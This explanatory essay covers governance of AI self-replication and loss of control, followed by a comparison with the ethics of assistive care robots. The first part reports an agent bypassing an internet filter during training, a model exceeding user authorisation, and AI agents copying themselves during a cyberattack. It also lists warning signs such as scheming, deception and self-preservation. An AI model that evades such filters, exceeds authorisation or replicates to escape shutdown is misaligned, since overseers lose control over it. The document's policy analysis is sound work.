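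Officials would first have to find out what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. After about a week of game time, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible. The participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could settle on an international response. A government that guessed wrong might retaliate against another country while the AI agents kept copying themselves.

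### When developers stopped themselves

Several times in 2026, AI companies stopped work they considered too risky. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

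OpenAI had more problems after the August pause. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

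These cases are evidence that developers can stop despite commercial pressure. OpenAI gave up a product launch in the face of fierce competition, before the model had harmed any customers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already observed in July that leading companies were holding back models that exceeded the companies' own risk thresholds.

But the companies were stopping work on hardware they controlled, which is much easier than recalling a published model or replacing one that a ministry depends on. They also decided for themselves when to stop and what counted as safe enough to resume. A company with less money or less concern for safety might have carried on, and outsiders might not have known.

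A pause by one developer also gives people only limited time to prepare. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that a company withholds today could appear within a year in a model that anyone can download. That time is still useful if people spend it fixing the weaknesses that the model would exploit.

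Slowing the whole field would buy more time, but companies would have to do it together. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that slowing development, if it could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing". The article argues that the company understates how hard the technology will be to control.

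### Principles, red lines and laws

An early rule on replication, in the Asilomar principles of 2017, calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Thousands of people signed the principles, but they are not legally binding, and nobody checks whether the signatories comply. The wording is also now too narrow, because it covers only systems *designed* to replicate, and Alibaba did not design its Qwen models for that.

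In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The agreement isn't binding, but the scientists asked governments to register the most powerful models and training runs so that governments could intervene.

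Under the Beijing rule, AI systems must not be able to copy themselves without human approval and assistance, whether or not they ever do so. The systems in Fudan's tests therefore broke the rule within a year, although no unauthorised copy escaped. A company that let an agent start extra copies of itself on the company's own servers would also break the rule, because it would have given approval but not assistance. A ban on unauthorised copying would be easier to defend, but it would take effect only after a copy had been made, whereas a limit on ability could in principle prevent the first one.

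The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its preamble mentions the risk of models "self-replicating". A 2025 code of practice explains how developers can do so. It lists loss of control as one of four risks they must assess, as Uuk and colleagues note. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. They assess their own models first, and the European Commission's AI Office can demand information, test models itself and impose fines.

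The EU rules don't ban self-replication, and they apply to developers rather than to a criminal who downloads a model. The assessments also depend on the quality of the tests behind them. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that none was a highly reliable guide to behaviour outside the laboratory. They warn regulators against relying too heavily on such results.

In the United States, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that might require the Department of Energy to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises the bill's definition of loss of control, which includes systems that act against human instructions, exceed their intended scope or resist being shut down. The bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it. Its definition is also very broad, since an assistant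 that ignores a request to keep an email short has acted against an instruction.

Courts can apply older laws in the meantime. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state claims that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. If California wins, other developers will have a strong reason to contain their agents better. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and it needs a defendant the court can find.

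### What became of the companies' thresholds

Anthropic used to treat self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. The first version, from September 2023, named "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" as one of the triggers for a higher safety level, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

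In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare safeguards faster, but the safeguards would no longer take effect automatically. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, another LessWrong post, objects that the company replaced replication as the trigger with a much riskier ability, doing AI research. The post suggests that a loss of control may already be possible by the time a model can do that research.

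The policy probably no longer includes the replication checkpoint either. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, an unsigned article, claims that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped replication from the policy's thresholds. This fits Anthropic's (2026) own notes on that year's revisions, which discuss thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons but don't mention replication.

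The same article says that OpenAI now treats replication as a research topic, so the company could release a model that can replicate itself. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 does list replication among its "research categories", which carry no threshold. But the article wrongly claims that both companies relaxed their rules as Palisade's results rose from 6 to 81 percent. Anthropic's downgrade in 2024 and OpenAI's change both came before the first Claude model in that comparison was released.

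There is a reasonable case for dropping the threshold. A developer can reduce the danger from a closed model by guarding its weights, whatever the model's abilities, and a threshold at Anthropic wouldn't affect other developers' open-weight models. But this argument relies on security, and a threshold would have obliged Anthropic to strengthen its security once a model became good at copying itself.

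Companies choose and change their own thresholds. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework". According to Live in the Future, version 3.0 dropped the company's commitment to halt development if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is. The thresholds in the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* are part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

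Outside oversight of Anthropic has increased slightly. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. That is better than having the company choose its own reviewers, but the trust is part of Anthropic's structure and doesn't answer to the public.

### Registers and warning signs

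Blycha and colleagues propose a public register of AI agents. Each entry would link an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it, and software would check the agent's actions against the relevant laws and contracts as it worked. Revoking the entry would act as a legal kill switch, because companies would deal only with registered agents. A copy that an agent made of itself would count as another agent, so an agent couldn't escape the rules by replicating.

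Such a register would work rather like number plates, which make an unregistered car conspicuous but don't stop anyone from driving it. Copies that needed to rent servers or find customers would have trouble earning money without being registered. But a copy on a hijacked television doesn't need to do business with anyone, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits. The register is still only a proposal, so no agent has to join and no one checks whether agents are registered. If governments required registration, they would run or supervise the register, and the companies dealing with agents would do most of the checking.

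Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, want to borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven warning signs:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of unintended goals
- gradual drift in a system's behaviour

The scale runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control has broken down and corrections no longer work. It does not list replication separately, but an agent that copied itself to avoid a shutdown would show at least one of the signs it does list.

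July's attack is hard to place on this scale. The agents showed several of the signs at once and did measurable harm, which suggests level 4. But the attack began in a controlled evaluation rather than in a product, and level 1 is for signs that appear only in such settings. A warning level is useful only if people have agreed in advance what to do when a system reaches it. Nobody is obliged to act on this scale, and the think tank plans to do the monitoring itself.

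### Whether to act before there is proof

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel adds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that institutions for independent assessment have barely begun to develop.

The dilemma is especially difficult for self-replication because a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous. Waiting is also riskier when a step can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights.

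A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause and r the share of that loss that acting now would prevent but acting later would not. If C is the cost of acting now, early action is worthwhile when

p × r × L > C

To use invented figures, a 1 percent chance of losing £10 trillion is an expected loss of £100 billion. If 5 percent of that can be prevented only by acting early, early action is worth up to £5 billion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. Their argument addresses the likelihood and size of the loss, but it doesn't show that any particular rule would help. A rule that careful companies obey and criminals ignore might prevent almost none of the loss.

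Existing research isn't enough to put a figure on p. Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible", but stress that this describes the quality of the evidence and isn't a probability. They think that weak evidence of an irreversible harm justifies more investment in testing, but that regulators shouldn't take resources away from risks with stronger evidence.

This is a serious concern because regulators have few staff who understand AI. An official who spends a year on runaway copies can't spend it on unfair benefits software or fraud, which are hurting people now. The conflict is smaller for some measures. For example, Uuk and colleagues point out that tests of replication also help show what criminals could do with a model.

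Rules could also put too much power in a few hands. The largest companies could most easily afford strict licensing, and a ban on open-weight models would leave everyone else dependent on those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that confining powerful AI to a few organisations makes society more fragile, because a single failure or abuse then does more damage. The UN panel warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could help authoritarians take control.

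The tension is greatest in proposals for a global halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AI development on its present course has a high likelihood of ending in catastrophe. It calls on governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. But whoever controlled such a switch would have great power over every other country's technology, and the paper itself lists permanent authoritarian rule among the dangers of AI. The proposal makes sense if catastrophe is as likely as the paper claims and several governments share control of the switch. If catastrophe is unlikely, or one government controls the switch, the proposal could do more harm than it prevents.

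Strong measures may lack political support. In early 2025, RAND researchers asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against catastrophic harm from AI. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that the experts had little optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. The events of 2026 may have changed some of their minds.

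Some precautions are worth taking even if no AI system ever replicates outside a laboratory. The Singapore Consensus now treats society's ability to withstand AI failures as a research priority in its own right, because preventing harm hasn't been enough. A ministry that practises paying pensions without its AI system will also cope better with a power cut or a bankrupt supplier. The rehearsal takes some staff time and slows payments for a few days, and it gives nobody new powers.

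## How the debate over assistive robots differs

People also worry about machines taking over in nursing homes and private houses, where assistive robots help disabled and older people with movement, daily tasks, monitoring or company. This worry is about how the robots affect individuals. A woman who can't get out of bed may see fewer people once a machine can lift her, or find that her family is watching her through its camera. Neither outcome requires a robot that copies itself or seeks power, and the best-known papers on care robots don't discuss whether AI systems could govern a country.

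### Machines that lift, watch and keep company

*Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) divides care robots into machines that assist, monitor or provide company. The assistive ones include My Spoon, a Japanese robot that feeds people, and Riba, which has a teddy bear's face and lifts people from a bed into a wheelchair. A powered suit called HAL detects the nerve signals its wearer sends when trying to move, then moves the limb. Assistive robots also include wheelchair-mounted arms, which someone with little use of her hands can steer with a joystick to pick up a glass or open a door.

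A monitoring robot such as CareBot follows an older person around the house with sensors and a camera, and reminds them to take their medicine. A retirement home in Osaka tried robot teddy bears that timed how quickly residents answered questions and alerted staff to unexpected changes. The best-known companion robot is PARO, a furry machine that looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn. It moves its flippers, opens and closes its eyes, and responds to voices and stroking.

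The ethics of an assistive robot depend heavily on who controls it. The person wearing a HAL suit decides where it goes, but a relative or a care home usually decides what a monitoring robot watches for.

### What the critics fear

*In the hands of machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) objects to assistive robots mainly because older people would lose human contact. Older Australians who live alone spend over 79 percent of their waking time by themselves, and some have no regular visitors except the people who come to wash them, feed them or clean. Staffing accounts for 75 to 80 percent of the running costs of homes for people who need a lot of care, so managers would have a strong reason to replace cleaners with machines if they could.

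Sparrow and Sparrow expect most care homes that adopt robots to cut staff hours, although engineers often say that robots will free staff to spend time talking to residents. Suppose a carer spends three hours a day with a resident, and a robot takes over one hour of lifting and washing. The home could keep all three hours, leaving one free for conversation, or cut the carer's time to two. Sparrow and Sparrow would accept machines that help staff turn residents in bed or carry trays, as long as nobody reduced staff hours, but they doubt that many homes would keep to that condition.

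Loneliness may also damage health. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This doesn't prove that loneliness causes dementia, because early dementia could also make people withdraw from others.

Sparrow and Sparrow's more controversial objection is about deception. Robots can't love anyone, so a person who feels loved by one is mistaken, and whoever gave her the robot encouraged the mistake. She may be happier, but they argue she is no better off, because people want to have friends, not just to believe that they do. They compare her with someone in a virtual reality machine that provides a convincing illusion of a better life.

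Sharkey and Sharkey think this is too simple. People can enjoy treating a robot as a pet while knowing that it's a machine, much as they enjoy a play. A robot can also give them something to talk about with visitors. One 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he began playing with a robot dog. But this reply is weaker for people with severe dementia, who may believe that the seal is alive and can't agree to a pretence. It is harder to say whether deceiving them is wrong. Taking the seal away would end the deception, but it might upset someone who will never understand why.

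Monitoring raises a more practical problem. An operator could steer a robot into someone's bedroom before she is dressed, and a person with Alzheimer's disease may forget that the robot is monitoring them. *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) draws on the views of older people and their carers, and discusses how such a robot can cause tension between older people, their relatives and professional carers. For example, a daughter may want to know at once if her father falls, but he may not want her to find out through the robot how much he drinks.

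Sharkey and Sharkey also fear that robots could make people feel like objects. They quote the dementia researcher Tom Kitwood's description of treating a person "as if they were a lump of dead matter". Carers who use a machine to lift people without asking them would be treating them in much the same way. A robot that can stop someone from doing something dangerous can also take away their freedom, which they call a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

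### Control over one's own help

Human carers can also take away people's dignity. Sharkey and Sharkey repeat an account from a British parliamentary report, in which a woman visited her husband in hospital and found him almost in tears. He had spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle. She told the nurse, who said not to worry because the staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that he could summon and direct to the toilet would have spared him this. Some people might prefer a machine for washing and toileting even if a kind human were available.

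Disabled people have argued about dependence for much longer than roboticists have. In 1972 Ed Roberts, who was paralysed from the neck down, and other disabled activists founded the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley, California. The movement that grew out of such groups holds that independence means deciding what help to get, when and from whom. In this sense, a woman who can't lift a spoon but tells her hired assistant when to get her up is independent, while a man who can dress himself but has to go to bed when the staff's night shift starts is not. By this standard, a robot makes its user more independent only if the user directs it.

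For this reason, some disabled people have helped to develop robots. Henry Evans, a Californian who lost his speech and nearly all his movement after a stroke in 2002, worked with researchers to control a robot through a computer that followed his head movements. He used the robot to shave himself and scratch an itch. In 2011 Cathy Hutchinson, who had been paralysed for nearly 15 years, used a brain implant to steer a robotic arm, pick up a bottle of coffee and drink from it. Both had help from teams of engineers, so their successes are better evidence of what people want from robots than of what they can buy.

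Such cases count against one of Sparrow and Sparrow's arguments. They doubt that having a robot carry out one's wishes amounts to autonomy, because autonomy also requires other people to take those wishes seriously. This may be true when a care home resident wants the staff to respect her opinion about where to put the furniture. But a man who wants to scratch his nose doesn't need anyone's recognition, and he wants to stop having to ask for help every time.

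Disabled people can also be critical of new devices. The writer and designer Liz Jackson coined the term "disability dongle" for an elegant invention that solves a problem disabled people didn't know they had. Someone who can't get into a building may prefer a ramp to a wheelchair that climbs stairs. Controlling one's own help therefore includes the right to refuse a robot and ask for more hours from a human assistant instead.

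Sparrow and Sparrow reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They propose testing each use of care robots with a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people hears from roboticists and their critics, discusses the matter at length and then votes. The options should include real alternatives, such as human care for fewer hours, and not just a robot or no care at all. Sparrow and Sparrow expect participants to reject most of the uses engineers have proposed.

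A poll would be a good way to decide what research a government should pay for, but a worse way to decide how someone is bathed. A person who would rather have a machine wash her shouldn't lose that choice just because most others prefer a nurse.

### What happened when people tried the robots

The largest PARO trial up to 2017 took place in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, randomly assigned whole homes to one of three groups, so that residents wouldn't come across another group's toys. In nine homes, 138 residents with dementia received PARO for 15 minutes three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents received the same seal with its robotic features turned off. The other 137 residents, in nine homes, received their usual care. A research assistant handed over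 the seal and left the resident alone with it, so any benefit was unlikely to come from human company.

The table compares the groups after ten weeks. The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, which give the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | PARO compared with the switched-off seal | PARO compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not applicable |
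| Talking to the seal | More (0.29) | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | More (0.20) |
| Agitation seen on video | No clear difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

An effect of 0.12 is very small. If the scores are normally distributed, a random resident from the PARO group would have calmed down more than a random resident from the usual-care group about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For an effect of 0.61, the figure is about 67 percent.

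PARO also lost some of its appeal. In the first week it gave residents clearly more pleasure than the switched-off seal did, but by the tenth week Moyle and colleagues no longer found a clear difference. Five weeks after the sessions ended, almost no benefit remained. A few residents became angry during the trial, for example when a session interrupted them or somebody took the seal away.

The results have some weaknesses. Many care workers left the agitation forms blank or incomplete. Each person who scored the videos worked on only one group, so a generous scorer could have made one group look better than another. This is unlikely to explain much, because checks found that the scorers agreed very closely. Residents spent at most seven and a half hours with the seal over ten weeks, and longer sessions might have had a different effect.

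Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough where money is short, and that PARO shouldn't replace staff time. If a motionless toy improves people's mood about as much as the robot does, the comfort probably doesn't depend on the robot appearing to respond. That weakens both the moral objection that PARO deceives people and the case for paying thousands of dollars for it.

Other PARO studies suggest that it matters who gets the seal and what one compares it with:

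- A study in the review *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* found that residents with milder dementia and less agitation gained more from PARO. A home that buys the seal for its most agitated residents may be disappointed.
- *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, another review, lists a study in which PARO reduced the number of steps residents took by day and by night. Less walking at night may mean better sleep, but less walking by day also means less exercise.
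- Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, gave 45 hospital patients two one-hour sessions with PARO and 42 others time with a research assistant.

Comparing robots with human attention is the right way to test Sparrow and Sparrow's main objection. Sharkey and Sharkey had complained that earlier studies compared robot pets with no visit, and that almost anything might help a person who is bored and alone. The decrease mentioned in the title of Cacchione and colleagues' paper doesn't by itself mean that the seal did better than the human visitor.

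#### A Japanese care home tries three robots

Trials measure a robot's effects on residents but can miss its effects on the workplace. The anthropologist James Wright spent three months with engineers on a large Japanese care-robot project and then seven months in a care home. He described the work in *Relatives and Robots*, an interview with fellow anthropologist Danely. According to Allison's review of Wright's 2023 book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the home tried three robots for six weeks each: a lifting machine called Hug, PARO, and a humanoid called Pepper, which helped with recreation.

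Hug, which lifts people, looked like the most useful of the three robots because lifting by hand hurts carers' backs. Wright says over 80 percent of the care workers reported back pain, although the figure in Allison's review is 58 percent. Yet the staff rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other two. One said it moved residents "like a piece of luggage", and the staff wanted to care for people with their own hands.

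Staff also had to clean, store, update and move the robots, which left less time for the residents. The director decided that none of the three had saved enough labour and kept none of them. The home was open to technology, since the staff kept their records on iPads and later adopted robot vacuum cleaners. Other homes seem to have been just as cautious. In a 2019 study of more than 9,000 Japanese care facilities, only about 10 percent had introduced a care robot of any kind.

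This evidence comes from one home using the machines of several years ago, so it's a poor guide to what better robots could do. It also reflects the opinions of staff more than those of residents. Some residents welcomed the robots, particularly PARO, according to Allison, but the director made the decision. A resident who hates being handled by strangers might have chosen to keep Hug. The engineers had made a similar mistake earlier by having very little contact with the people who would use their machines. Wright wants those people involved at every stage, from design to disposal, because otherwise robots become "solutions in search of problems".

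Sparrow and Sparrow predicted that care homes would use robots to cut staff, which did not happen here. But these robots created work, so managers had no opportunity to cut staff, and we still don't know what they would do if robots saved work.

### Where the two debates part

The phrase "loss of control" has a different meaning in each debate. Sharkey and Sharkey use it to mean an older person's feeling that she no longer runs her own life. Researchers who study AI risk use it to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A robot that does exactly what a care home's manager wants and ignores the resident can be safe in the second sense but oppressive in the first.

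| Question | Assistive robots | Self-replicating AI systems that govern |
|---|---|---|
| Whose power is at stake? | That of carers, relatives, care homes and manufacturers | That of AI systems, or of people who use them to seize power |
| Over whom? | The person who receives help, and sometimes the staff | Institutions and everyone who depends on them |
| Does copying matter? | Hardly, because a factory makes each robot | It makes AI systems harder to remove, but they could govern without unauthorised copies |
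| Who is answerable? | The manufacturer, the care home or whoever set the robot up | The developer or operator, if anyone can trace the copies to one |
| What evidence exists? | Trials with residents, interviews and fieldwork | Laboratory tests, a few incidents and arguments about the future |
| Can people reverse the harm? | They can usually remove the robot, but not undo an injury or months of isolation | Perhaps not, if copies have spread or institutions can't work without them |
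| Which remedies fit? | Consent, a way to override the robot, privacy rules and minimum staffing | Guarded weights, containment, limits on compute and practised fallbacks |

A health service can reasonably demand better evidence about care robots than governments can about self-replicating AI, because care robots are safer to test. Researchers can give a robotic seal to 138 people and take it away if it upsets them. Nobody could safely run a similar trial of an AI that copies itself beyond human control.

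Responsibility is also easier to settle in care, although it isn't simple. Sharkey and Sharkey ask who would be to blame if an older person in a powered suit kicked a nurse. A court might have to choose between the wearer and the manufacturer, but it could locate both.

Some cases fall near the line between the debates, and three of them help to show where it runs.

### A robot that overrides its user

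Suppose a robot blocks the front door when it judges that an older woman is about to put herself in danger. She can't overrule it, so it controls part of her life. But her daughter can change the settings and the manufacturer can withdraw the robot, so by the overruling test it doesn't govern the household. The daughter has gained power over her mother, which she exercises through the robot.

The robot would also often be wrong. Imagine that the woman goes out 300 times a year and that three of those outings are dangerous, because she is confused and it is the middle of the night. The robot recognises 90 percent of the dangerous outings and mistakes 5 percent of the safe ones for dangerous. It then stops about 3 dangerous outings and 15 safe ones:

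3 × 0.90 = 2.7

297 × 0.05 ≈ 14.9

So the robot is wrong about 85 percent of the times it stops her, even though it sounds accurate. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a mistake. If the robot says "It's three in the morning" and lets her pass, the mistake delays her a few seconds, but if it locks the door, she may miss seeing a friend.

Sharkey and Sharkey describe a better arrangement in a flat fitted with sensors for a man with dementia. The system turned off the cooker or the taps if he left them on, but he could turn them on again. When he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter's voice encouraging him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, it alerted the staff. He slept better and had fewer problems with incontinence, though this is only one man's experience.

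In another work from the same year, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) assume that society has a duty of care and ask how to balance that duty against people's rights. They think the answer depends partly on a person's age and mental faculties. They also ask whether a robot should throw someone off a balcony because that person tells it to. Few people would say yes, so obeying every order can't be right. These are old questions in nursing and family life, and answering them doesn't require a theory of AI takeover.

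### A fleet that runs on one model

Suppose a company has robots in 10,000 homes, all running the same AI model, and can update them all overnight. The company installs the copies, so this isn't self-replication, but using identical copies still matters because they can all go wrong at once.

If each of the company's 10,000 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any day, independently of the others, about ten fail each day and the company can send people to help. If instead a shared flaw disables them all on one day in 1,000, the average number of failures is the same, but on that day 10,000 people may be stuck in bed and there won't be enough helpers. Human carers also make mistakes and catch flu, but rarely all on the same day.

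Less serious versions of this have already happened. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would stop working because it depended on the company's online service. Earlier that year, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted insults through the speakers. A hijacked robot that helps people out of bed could do much more harm.

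This case belongs to both debates. While the company controls the updates, the main questions are about product safety and competition law. Someone who captured the update system could make a strong threat, since users couldn't simply stop using the robots. If an AI agent captured it and installed itself on the robots, the copies would have physical access to people's homes, although a powerful model probably wouldn't fit on the robots' own chips. Much the same precautions make sense against either attacker. The company should test each update on a few robots first, and every robot should be able to do its basic tasks without a connection.

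### A care system that can't manage without robots

Sparrow and Sparrow imagine a home in which robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who never have to deal with anyone except each other, their families and community workers. They call this a dystopia, although they accept that roboticists aren't aiming for it. They object to the residents' loneliness. There would be a further problem if every home in a country worked this way, because the country couldn't easily reverse the change.

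Suppose the country once had 400,000 care workers and has replaced half of them with robots. If it can train 20,000 new workers a year, it would need ten years to replace the 200,000 it lost, even if none of the others retired. During that time it would have to accept whatever prices and conditions the robots' manufacturers set. In this example, the country's dependence on the robots gives power to the manufacturers rather than to the robots themselves.

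If an AI system also decided how much care each person received, and no official could in practice reverse its decisions, it would govern that part of public life. This could happen through gradual disempowerment. The people most affected would struggle to resist, because many of them couldn't go on strike or even leave the building.

Japan's experience suggests that such a system is a long way off, since most homes in the 2019 study had no care robots. Sparrow and Sparrow thought in 2006 that robots were very unlikely to play a significant part in lifting, bathing or fetching things in the near to medium term. But in a later paper, *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow acknowledged that the technology could improve faster than pessimists forecast. If it did, objections based on robots' clumsiness would fail, but those about loneliness and dependence would become more serious, because homes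 would have more reason to buy the machines.

### What goes wrong when people merge the debates

Treating assistive robots as the start of an AI takeover could harm disabled people. If staff had to approve everything a robot does, for example, a man would have to ask a nurse before his own robot could scratch his nose. Off switches also need more thought here than in a data centre. A lifting robot that stops as soon as somebody presses the button could leave a person hanging in the air, so it should lower them first. The person being lifted should also be able to reach the button.

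It would also be a mistake to dismiss the larger worry because care robots are harmless or clumsy. PARO, the robotic seal, can't copy its software to another machine, and people lose interest in it after ten weeks, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need bodies. Better robots would matter mainly by making AI systems less dependent on people for maintenance, and a trial of PARO gives almost no information about that.

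Merging the debates can also make the complaints of people who receive care seem trivial. It matters to an old man whether a robot knocks before it enters his bedroom, and the problem is easy to fix, but it can seem unimportant compared with the end of human government.
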